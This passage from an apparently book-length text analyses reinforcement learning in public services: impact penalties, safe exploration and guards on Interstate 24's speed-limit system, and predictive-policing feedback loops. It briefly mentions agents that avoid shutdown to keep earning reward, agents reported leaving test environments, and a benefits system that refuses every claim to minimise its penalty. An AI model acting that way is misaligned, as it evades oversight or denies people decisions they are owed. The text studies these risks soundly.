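with both averages taken over the objectives that might be true. Relative to reward, then, ability has a weight of p/(1 − p). A one-in-three chance of correction at each step gives a weight of 0.5, and a one-in-twenty chance gives about 0.05.

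The model resembles what happens in a public service, where a council may learn what its reward left out only when complaints arrive. But where complaints take years to reach anyone, p is tiny, so the formula gives little weight to keeping options open, even though a mistake would last longest there. Protection then has to come from the average reward, which helps only if the designers considered the missing objective as a possibility.

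The result also does not justify AUP. In the derived formula, a gain in ability counts in the agent's favour, whereas AUP penalises it. The paper rewrites the formula with an inaction baseline, but the baseline term is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The researchers acknowledge that they did not derive any existing method from their model and that choosing a baseline remains "more of an art than a science".

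The experiment used the crate and person puzzles and revealed the true objective at step ten. Across 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent beat an agent with no penalty 78% of the time in the crate puzzle but only 49% of the time in the person puzzle. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### Whose options the penalty protects

AUP measures what the system itself can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP therefore protects the system's own options, and instead treats harm to the people affected as the first concern.

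The objection matters a great deal at the hypothetical junction where a new signal timing keeps pedestrians waiting. The controller can restore the old timing at any moment, and AUP gives only small penalties to changes that are easy to reverse. The controller's sensors also register only cars and lights, so no auxiliary goal defined on their readings can depend on pedestrians. For both reasons, the penalty would be close to zero. A designer could add a pedestrian sensor and a goal about crossing times, but anyone who thought of that could have included pedestrians in the reward instead.

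So impact penalties are best suited to physical damage that a system can detect but cannot undo. Much of the harm that public services do doesn't fit that description. For example, a suspended payment can be restored in the database in a few seconds, but the claimant may already have missed the rent.

### Undoing, improving and setting the weight

Lindner and colleagues found further problems with each of the three design choices. The stepwise baseline removes all offsetting, even when it is useful. In an example they take from Krakovna's later work, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. A traffic controller that holds every light at red for an ambulance would likewise get no credit for letting the other drivers go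 afterwards.

In that later work, from 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting but continuing to give the reward for as long as the task stays done, so that the system would lose reward by undoing it. Lindner's team doubts that this is enough. Many tasks, such as controlling traffic, have no finished state, and a system that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing a task, which the system should not undo, from the steps towards it, which it may undo. They leave open how this would work for tasks without an end.

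The usual measures of change also don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and his co-authors imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and loses points for each kilogram of waste. It will choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty solves this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one lets the toxic waste out. The same penalty would discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost.

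*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) responds by keeping the stepwise baseline and penalising only negative effects. This requires an estimate of how good each state is, but impact penalties were originally attractive because nobody had to supply one.

The penalty's weight is hard to set because the useful range can be narrow. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system acts, but a single reduction can be enough to make an inactive system cause harm. Krakovna's team tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever scored best on the true objective. A public body would be using a penalty because it cannot write down the true objective, so it could not choose a weight this way.

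Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight automatically and apply the idea to language-model agents. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default. The weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, at rates that steer the frequency of harm towards a chosen target. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the reward. However, it requires someone to notice each harm and a default action that is safe.

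Other work on language-model agents considers only whether actions can be reversed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR that blocks actions which are hard to reverse. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software tools, which lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) note in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that confining agents to their own tasks also rules out harmless help.

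### Doing nothing when the law requires action

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and her co-authors noticed this flaw themselves. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so there would be no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use impact penalties for continuous control until someone has solved this problem. Traffic signals are a case of continuous control. For the simple controller that either keeps the green light or switches it, the closest option to doing nothing is keeping the green, which leaves the side road on red for ever in a simulation of the future.

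The baseline can do more damage in offices that owe people a decision. For example, a benefits system might earn 1 point for each claim it decides and lose half a point for each unit of change in what the claimant can afford, compared with leaving the claim undecided. If paying an eligible claimant changes this by 4 units, paying scores 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Refusing leaves the claimant as poor as before, so it scores 1. The system therefore refuses everybody, and its measured impact is zero. Penalising only losses would not fix this, because paying and refusing would then both score 1.

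The law treats both an unlawful refusal and an endless delay as failures, so the baseline should be what the office owes the claimant. One way to approximate this is to use what a caseworker would have decided. If the caseworker would have paid, paying scores 1 and refusing scores −1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar reference point, the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human, which Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post. Kosoy proposed it for judging performance, but it could also be used in a penalty.

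The office would still have to predict the caseworker's decision, probably from old files that contain mistakes. It would also have to decide whether the imagined caseworker answers on time or after the six-month backlog that led the office to buy the system. Engineers should not settle that question alone, because the answer determines which delays count as harm.

### Penalising harm to individuals

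In May 2026, Li, Wu and Shi, in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a penalty that concerns the people a system acts on. A policy that does best on average can leave some of them worse off than another action would have. Their method therefore scores an action as

outcome − β × harm rate

where β is the weight. The harm rate is the probability that a person in a given situation does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. The reference can be a fixed treatment or whatever the existing policy would have done.

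Their introductory example has four patients who receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each point it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4. At the second point, surgery gives an average of 3 per patient and medication 2.75, so any β above 0.5 favours medication.

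They then applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β at 5, the outcome fell by 16% to 5.11 and the harm rate by 70% to 8.1%. The treatment pattern already in the data did worse than both, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

The method makes harm to individuals less likely but does not guarantee anyone protection. In the HIV test, about one decision in twelve would still have left the patient worse off than the reference treatment. The harm rate measures how many people are harmed, not how badly, so a slight loss counts as much as a disastrous one. Li and colleagues also offer a version that uses the expected size of the loss.

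A more basic difficulty is that nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. A patient who had surgery did not also have medication, so the harm rate depends on an assumption about how closely the two outcomes are correlated. Suppose outcomes average 10 with surgery and 9 with medication, each with a standard deviation of 2. Under the paper's formula, surgery harms 36% of patients if the two outcomes are unrelated, but only 13% if their correlation is 0.9. The correlation cannot be determined from the data, so the researchers recommend trying a range of values. In the HIV test, this moved the harm rate at the same β from 8.1% to about 11%. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

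Compared with AUP, this proposal protects the right party, and with a sensible reference action it can handle cases where the system has a duty to act. But it protects people only on the outcome someone chose to measure, so it does not solve the problem of things missing from the reward. It also assumes that treating one person does not affect another, which is reasonable for pills but not for a service with a fixed number of places. When SAHELI moves a health worker's call from one mother to another, the first mother is worse off than under the old list, however much the second gains. A heavy penalty on individual harm would therefore keep the calls going to the mothers who already receive them.

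## Harm done during training, and the guards used on Interstate 24

Impact penalties and other changes to the reward help only once a system has learned which actions earn a high reward. Before that, a system with an excellent reward function behaves no better than one with a terrible reward function. If a system learns on a real road, drivers suffer the consequences of its early mistakes.

The variable speed limits on Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville give an idea of the harm a system could do to drivers during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe 67 overhead signs, each of which can show 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. US standards let the limit fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as traffic approaches a queue. Two neighbouring signs have 25 possible combinations of limits, and 6 of them break this rule. An untrained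 system that picked limits at random would therefore show drivers a forbidden drop at about 16 places along the road at any moment.

Even a nearly finished system would be dangerous if it kept exploring. The signs update every 30 seconds, which amounts to about 193,000 decisions a day across all of them, so exploring in only 1% of decisions would post about 1,900 random speed limits a day. The system would also learn slowly from crashes. At the rate Zhang and colleagues recorded before the signs went live, there would be roughly one crash for every 138,000 decisions, so many crashes would have to happen before the system learned which limits prevent them.

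Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the harm from the trials within acceptable limits. Amodei and colleagues included it among their five problems, alongside negative side effects. The caution needed depends on the worst harm a single trial can cause. Greece's Eva could explore on real travellers because a badly chosen Covid test usually does little harm, whereas setting the wrong speed limit can cause a driver to crash into the back of a stationary queue.

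### A cap on expected cost

Researchers often treat safety during learning as a problem of constrained RL. The designer leaves harm out of the reward and records it as a separate cost, c, at each step. The system then has to

maximise the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

while keeping the average of c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … at or below d

where d is the cap. An impact penalty requires the designer to say how much reward a unit of harm is worth. A cap requires only a statement of how much harm is tolerable, which is closer to how public bodies write safety rules. In practice, many algorithms turn the cap back into a penalty, and raise its weight whenever the average cost is too high.

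A cap on average harm does not rule out a single disaster. Suppose the cap is an average of one injury per 1,000 days, with no discounting of future injuries. One policy injures one person every 1,000 days. Another injures 100 people in a pile-up once every 100,000 days and nobody otherwise. Both meet the cap exactly, so if the second earns slightly more reward, a system that maximizes reward under the cap should choose it.

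Testing is unlikely to reveal the difference. The pile-up has a 99% chance of never happening in 1,000 simulated days, so the more dangerous policy would usually appear to have no drawback. The designer could add another limit, such as requiring the chance of more than ten injuries in one day to stay below one in a million. In theory this excludes the pile-up, but nobody can estimate so small a probability from a few thousand days of data.

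The cap applies to the final policy, so an algorithm without extra safeguards may exceed it many times during training.

When engineers can state a safety rule exactly, it is simpler to remove the forbidden actions from the system's list of choices. The I-24 engineers did this for the 10 mph rule and kept all exploration inside a simulator.

### Training the speed limits

The signs stand about half a mile apart along 17 miles of road that carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. There are 34 signs for westbound traffic into Nashville and 33 for eastbound traffic. Each sign has its own controller, but all the controllers use the same learned policy. Every 30 seconds, a controller receives the speed and density of traffic at its own sensor and at the next sign upstream (the one drivers pass earlier). It also receives the speed limit just chosen for the next sign downstream. The controllers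 therefore decide in order, starting with the last sign drivers pass and working upstream.

The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The adaptability term penalises high speed limits in congested traffic, the safety term rewards limits that fall smoothly as drivers approach the end of a queue, and the mobility term rewards high limits when the road is clear. All three terms score the posted limits, so crashes and lost time affect the reward only through proxies.

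Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight controllers and one busy on-ramp. Each run covered two hours, with heavy traffic in the first hour and half as much in the second. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the limits by choice, although those drivers also slow down the cars behind them. They then tested the policy on a simulated copy of the westbound road, with 34 controllers, several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance.

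The engineers then ran open-loop tests, in which the policy received live data from the road and calculated speed limits, but the signs did not show them. They compared the results with the actual traffic and adjusted the rules around the policy until they were satisfied. Open-loop testing exposes software faults and strange decisions without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show how drivers would respond, because no driver sees the limits. The policy began controlling the signs on 8 March 2024.

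It is a little unclear whether the system has kept learning since then. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) states that it is "now learning from real-world scenarios". But Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, describe a policy taken from the simulator, with software updates that engineers test for weeks before release, and mention no exploration on the road. The department may mean that engineers use the new data to improve the system, which would be much safer than letting the policy experiment on drivers.

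### Masking forbidden limits

The safety term in the reward encourages the policy to follow the 10 mph rule but can't guarantee it. The engineers therefore added a mask, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. For each sign, the mask removes every speed limit more than 10 mph above the limit chosen for the next sign downstream. If the downstream sign will show 30, the options are 30 and 40; if it will show 50, they are 30, 40, 50 and 60.

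If the sign at the back of a queue shows 30 mph, the signs before it can show at most 40, 50, 60 and 70, so the nearest sign that can show 70 is two miles upstream. The mask doesn't restrict how much the limit rises from one sign to the next, because drivers leaving a queue can speed up safely.

The mask, unlike a cap on expected cost, works on every decision, however unusual the traffic. Nobody could write a similar mask for "do not cause a crash"; this one is possible because its rule involves only two numbers that the controller already has.

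### The guards that follow the mask

After the policy has chosen from the remaining limits, three safety guards can change the result.

**Speed matching** keeps the limit close to the actual speed of traffic. It acts only when the policy chooses 30 mph, or chooses 70 mph on a crowded road. The guard then sets the limit to the speed of traffic, rounded up to the next multiple of 10. For example, if the policy chooses 70 in dense traffic moving at 34 mph, the sign shows 40. If the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 52 mph, the guard raises the limit to 60. But if the next sign shows 40, the guard raises it only to 50, because of the 10 mph rule.

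**The maximum-limit guard** lowers any limit that exceeds the legal maximum for that part of the road. Most signs have a maximum of 70 mph, but some have 65 or 55, and operators can set lower ones for roadworks.

**The debounce guard** removes any rise in the speed limit that lasts for only one sign. If drivers would pass signs showing 30, 60 and then 50, the guard lowers the 60 to 50. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system, gives a formula that would lower it to 30 instead.

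Safety is only one of several purposes these guards serve. The traffic centre required speed matching partly so that it could easily explain the limits to motorists, even though this rules out some more ambitious ways of breaking up traffic waves. A public body may well accept slightly worse control in return for decisions that people understand.

Because the maximum-limit guard runs after the mask, it can also create too large a drop between signs. Suppose a sign with a maximum of 55 mph chooses 60. The mask lets the sign before it choose 70, and the guard then cuts the 60 to 55, which leaves a drop of 15 mph. The published formulas do not prevent this, so the traffic centre's own software, which checks the limits against the constraints before displaying them, would have to catch it.

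None of the guards can detect incorrect sensor readings. If the radar showed a clear road where a queue had formed, the signs could display 70 and pass every check.

### How often the policy gets its way

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, the learned policy operates "up to 98% of the time", and the guards override it for the rest. That figure excludes every sign with a legal maximum below 70 mph. The policy learned in a simulator where every sign could show 70, so on a clear road it keeps choosing 70 for these signs too, and the guard keeps correcting it. The table gives the share of decisions from March to September 2024 that no guard changed.

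| Signs counted | Westbound, all day | Westbound, peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Only signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Across all signs, the guards changed about 5.3 million of the 34 million decisions. Most of these changes were routine corrections to a legal maximum, which is a reason to leave them out of the count. Even without them, the daily average makes the policy look better than it is, because for much of the day the road is clear and 70 mph is obviously the right limit. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the choice of limit matters most, the guards changed about one decision in seven.

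The figures also count a decision as the policy's own even when the mask had already removed the option the policy would have chosen, so they don't measure how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask. A decision that passes every guard may still be a bad one.

### How good the warnings are

A better test is whether the signs warn drivers about slow traffic. Zhang and colleagues tested this by tracing virtual cars through traffic speeds recorded on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. When a car slowed below 30 mph between two signs, they counted the warning as successful if the first sign had shown 30. They counted a warning as false if a sign showed 30 but the car then stayed above 40.

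| Method and data | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, judged by its own radar sensors | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy, judged by roadside cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older hand-written rules, judged by roadside cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |

The radar data give speeds averaged across lanes and over 90 seconds, which can hide a short wave of stopped traffic. If a wave doesn't appear in the data, the policy can't detect it, and an evaluation based on the same sensors won't count a missed warning. A network of 276 cameras along about four miles of the road recorded speeds in much finer detail and revealed the missed warnings. A public body that evaluates a system only with the data the system uses is likely to overestimate how well it works.

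The comparison with the older rules is the best evidence that learning improved the system. Given the same radar data, the learned policy missed 11.4% of the slowdowns, while the rules missed 25.6%. However, the learned policy controlled the signs at the time, so it may have influenced the traffic on which both methods were judged. Some of the misses were also partial, since a sign showing 40 counts as a miss even though it tells drivers to slow down.

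Better sensors would help too. When the researchers gave the learned policy camera data instead of radar data, its success rate rose to 94.0%, with fewer false warnings. This increase was more than a third as large as the gain from replacing the rules with the learned policy, and it required no change to the policy.

The learned policy also responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rules. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the congestion began, and some staff now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign that something has happened.

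### Where the 26% comes from

According to the 2025 paper, the speed-limit system "has reduced the crash rate by 26%". The signs went live on 20 June 2023, and the figure compares the year before with the year after. A limit counts as active when it is below the sign's maximum. For the earlier year, the researchers ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when the limits would have been active.

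| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The paper does not show how it calculated the 26%, but it is probably the sum of 14 and 12. The reasoning would be that crashes were increasing anyway, as they did in the inactive periods, and that the signs both cancelled this increase and produced a fall. Calculating the difference as a ratio gives 23.5%. The total number of crashes hardly changed, though traffic grew by 6.6%.

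The reasoning holds only if crashes in queues and crashes on a clear road would have grown at the same rate without the signs. They may not have, because they have different causes. The Tennessee Department of Transportation found that crashes rose by about 19% on nearby I-65 and 9% on I-40 over the same period, which gives some support for a rising trend.

More seriously for anyone interested in RL, the "after" year combines the learned policy with the system that came before it. The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of that year, or 28% of it, so the 26% is an estimate for variable speed limits in general. Variable limits can reduce crashes without any learning. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% after such limits came into use, years before a learned policy was used on a real highway.

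### Later evaluations

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's report uses a different crash database and compares each phase separately with the average for the same months in earlier years.

| Phase | Crashes, earlier years | Crashes, this phase | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, before the decision-support software (June–September 2023) | 448 | 369 (−18%) | 6 → 4 |
| Hand-written rules (September 2023–February 2024) | 827 | 822 (−1%) | 14 → 17 |
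| Learned policy (March–December 2024) | 1,528 | 1,283 (−16%) | 27 → 30 |

Crash figures were far better under the learned policy than under the rules, but the policy may not be the reason. Crashes fell by even more in the first three months, when neither was in use, so changes of this size clearly have other causes. Drivers had also had longer to get used to the signs by the time the learned policy was introduced. The increase in serious-injury crashes, from 27 to 30, is also inconclusive because it could easily be chance.

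The report also states that crash costs rose by 14%, or $32 million, under the learned policy, and attributes the increase to serious injuries. Its own figures do not support this. Three more serious-injury crashes would add about $3.8 million, and the fall in fatal crashes from nine to eight would save $13.2 million.

Crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, 36% of the crashes that the roadside cameras detected appeared in neither of the two official databases. Operators now log a larger share of crashes, partly because the signs alert them, so any comparison based on their records would make the system look worse.

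Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used a stronger method. They used nearby stretches of I-40 and I-65 to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs, and compared this with the actual number. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% lower than predicted, and crashes that only damaged property were 3.8% lower. Across all levels of severity, their figures imply a fall of about 6%. The fall in rear-end crashes is plausible because queue warnings should prevent crashes of that type. However, the study does not separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the rules.

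The study reports an 18.1% fall in crashes with suspected serious injuries, but its table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.3, which would be a rise of 16%. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, since 24 crashes would match the stated fall. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) then gives 18.1% as the fall in all crashes, about three times what the study's figures imply.

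The fall in secondary crashes (those that happen in the queue behind an earlier crash) also looks smaller over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues reported a 50% fall, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. For almost the same two years, Gu and Han counted a fall from 97 to 78, or 20%. The number went back up to 96 in the following year, the first full year under the learned policy.

Drivers seem to have lost some time in exchange for the added safety. Gu and Han found that after the signs went live, peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. The typical peak-hour delay per mile rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes westbound and from 1.02 to 1.11 minutes eastbound. They think the cautious speed-limit settings are a likely cause of the longer congestion, but traffic also increased, and westbound journeys had been getting slower for years. If the signs did cause part of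 the delay, a transport department could reasonably accept that for the sake of fewer crashes.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation estimated that the project yields $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimated $1.13. Part of the gap comes from the department's longer time horizon and lower discount rate. The department also counted one avoided fatal crash a year, which accounts for 44% of its annual safety benefit. Gu and Han left out fatal crashes because there were too few to support any claim.

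By July 2026, the headline figure for the reduction in crashes had dropped to 14%, which covers only periods when the variable speed limits were active. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports this figure but still attributes the reduction to the AI system, although the result comes mostly from the months before the learned policy took over.

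### What simulation cannot remove

Training in a simulator kept the controllers' early mistakes off the road, but the real road differs from the simulator. To measure the difference, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took ten samples of what the controllers observed in simulation and ten from real westbound peak hours, and calculated how far each sample would have to shift to match each of the others. The simulated samples closely resembled one another, while real days varied more. The gap between simulation and reality was larger than the differences within either group.

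They concluded from the guards' infrequent corrections that the policy was robust to this mismatch. This is weak evidence, because the guards check whether a limit is permitted, and a policy could always pass that check while giving poor warnings. The later camera data are much better evidence that the policy works on the real road, though they also show that it misses about one slowdown in nine.

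Some differences between the simulation and the real road were easy to find. The designers trained the policy with sensor data that updated every minute and with the same maximum limit everywhere, but the real sensors report every 30 seconds and the maximum varies. Engineers can correct such differences or write a guard for them. Weather, unusual vehicles and the habits of real drivers are harder to simulate, and even a more detailed simulator would omit anything its designers had not thought of.

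A simulator also protects the public only if the system can't act outside it. A speed-limit policy inside traffic software has no way to act outside it, but AI companies disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and affected outside systems.

Even an accurate simulator can become outdated, because drivers adapt to the system. Gu and Han found that drivers in the fast lane were the least likely to keep to the limits, especially in the morning rush into Nashville. They warn that the system will probably become less effective if commuters get used to ignoring the signs because nobody enforces them. In the simulator, the researchers set in advance the share of drivers who obeyed, so the policy never encountered drivers who had stopped believing the signs.

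## Systems that learn from data their own decisions produce

Many public services see results only or mostly where they act, which is called selective observation. A tax office finds out whether a return was false only if it audits the return, and police find drug offences mostly where they patrol. The radar on Interstate 24, by contrast, records traffic at every sign, whatever limit the sign shows.

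In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Selective observation creates this loop when a service retrains its system on the cases the service found. The loop can do harm even when no user is hostile and the reward is sound.

### Old bias and new loops

A feedback loop can create bias even if the first records were perfect, though people often confuse this with bias that was in the records from the start. *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing* (Lum, 2017) describes police records as "neither complete nor representative" because they leave out many crimes and over-represent some groups. A system that learned only once from such records would repeat their bias without adding to it.

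Data from Oakland, California, suggest how large the old bias can be. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) used 609 past incidents from the area with the most records and 7 from an area picked at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates based on public-health data put drug use in the two areas at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. If those estimates are roughly right, most of the gap existed before any algorithm directed patrols.

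Better records would fix the bias already in the data but not a feedback loop, because the system's decisions would soon skew the records again. Better records are also hard to get. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas to find unusual patterns, but warns that an unusual pattern does not reveal how much crime is missing.

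### The urn model

Ensign and her co-authors studied PredPol, a program that several American police forces have used to choose where to patrol. PredPol models crime much as earthquakes are modeled, with each recorded incident temporarily raising the predicted risk in that area. It has no reward, so it is not strictly RL. But a force that patrols wherever PredPol predicts the most crime, and then enters what the patrols find into the program, behaves much like a bandit algorithm that never explores.

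In the simplest version of the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ideally, the share of red balls would settle at A's true share of crime.

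If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random level. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so collecting more data does not reliably bring the system closer to the correct share of 50%.

If the rates differ, call them λ_A and λ_B, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls. The chance that the next ball added is red is

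n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

To learn the true share, the system would need λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The ball counts enter the formula because the officer can discover crime only in the district they visit that day. Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, however small the difference. Their example uses rates of 10% and 11%.

### A run with two districts

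Suppose a police force makes 1,000 patrols a month in two districts, North and South. A patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South, so South's fair share of patrols is 52.4%. The force splits patrols evenly in the first month, then divides each later month's patrols in proportion to the crimes it discovered the month before.

| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes found in North | Crimes found in South |
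|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24.2 | 83.4 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 |

In month 2 the force splits its patrols exactly right. But South's lead in that month's discoveries comes partly from its higher crime rate and partly from its extra patrols, and the force attributes all of it to the crime rate. It therefore counts the same 10% difference again every month, and after two years South gets 91% of the patrols. Meanwhile, total discoveries have risen from 105 to 109 a month, so anyone who watched only the total would think the system was improving.

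The speed of the loop depends on how quickly a system discards old data. This force's loop is fast because it discards everything older than a month. The basic urn model keeps all its data, and its loop is very slow. Starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring chance, South's share would take about 37 years to reach 60% and billions of years to reach 90%. The proof about 10% and 11% is correct, but little can be concluded from it alone about what a police force would experience. When Ensign's team gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day and used the Oakland figures, the model ended up sending every patrol to the busiest area, although that area's fair share against the second-busiest was 56.7%.

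### The correction

Their remedy is to discard some of the discoveries, keeping each one with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the *other* district. In month 2 the force would keep 52.4% of North's discoveries and 47.6% of South's, leaving about 24.9 and 27.4. The ratio of South's to North's is then 1.1, which matches the true ratio, so South's share of patrols stays at 52.4%. Dividing each district's discoveries by its number of patrols would have the same effect.

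The correction changes only the program's input data, so a police force can apply it without access to the vendor's code. In year-long simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied greatly from run to run. With the correction, they were still noisy but varied around the right share.

The correction needs some patrols in every district, since it cannot reweight records that don't exist. It also assumes that the rate at which patrols discover crime matches the true crime rate. If officers in South write up minor offences that officers in North ignore, the corrected data will still make South look worse. Ensign and her colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work under those conditions.

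### When residents report the crime

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler object in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that most of these systems use data on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and car theft. Brantingham and Mohler are not neutral, since they helped write the paper that set out PredPol's method, but their objection is a good one because residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby.

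Ensign's team concluded from their urn model that reported crime weakens the feedback loop but cannot remove it. Their formula suggests that the remaining distortion can be small. With reported and discovered crime weighted equally, South gets 53.6% of patrols rather than the 52.4% that matches its share of crime, which hardly matters. Between Oakland's two busiest areas, the busiest gets about 60% rather than 57%. However, their PredPol simulation remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents, so the formula is only partly reassuring.

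Victims' crime reports have their own bias, as the New York building complaints did. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) point out that research on crime discovered by police has limited implications for systems trained on victims' reports. They simulated crime in Bogotá and found that districts where victims report less got fewer predicted hot spots than their crime justified. The simulation included no patrols, so a feedback loop could not have caused this.

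### What happened in real cities

The runaway result comes from models. The field studies measured something else.

Brantingham and his co-authors used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

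This is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. But it is almost no evidence about feedback loops, because the longest of the three experiments lasted only 239 days, and any distortion that built up in the crime records would probably have affected the analysts' maps too.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to observing the mechanism. In November 2019 a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which moved some of the target areas. PredPol kept calculating the old areas in the background, so Jabri could compare places that officers were told to patrol with similar places that no longer appeared on their maps. Patrols reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. They also appeared to increase recorded traffic incidents, and racial disparities in arrests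 widened.

Patrols therefore changed the records in opposite directions for different offences. A system trained on traffic offences would send more patrols to wherever it had already sent them, while one trained on robbery would tend to send them elsewhere, since the patrols had prevented some of the robberies. The robbery loop limits itself, although it can make a district look safe when only the patrols are keeping robberies down. The jurisdiction used serious crimes as its inputs, so the runaway feedback in the urn model was unlikely there. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a force chooses to include.

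In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot-spot policing, which maps where recorded crime is densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. When the systems used data on all types of crime, the feedback loop in some cases moved police towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier work on Oakland had found.

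The paper's abstract says that PredPol amplified bias faster, which would be worrying over a longer period, but this depends on the measure. In five of the eight scenarios, the racial gap in police presence changed fastest with hot-spot maps based on the latest month. The simulation also treated recorded crime as the true crime and gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, so it left out the uneven reporting that Akpinar's team studied. Its most useful finding is that a simple map can have the same feedback loop as a sophisticated program, so replacing PredPol with a map would not get rid of the problem.

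### How Eva avoided the loop

Greece faced a different kind of selective observation in the summer of 2020. It could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for Covid-19, and could identify infected travellers only by testing them. From 6 August to 1 November, the Eva system selected which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry.

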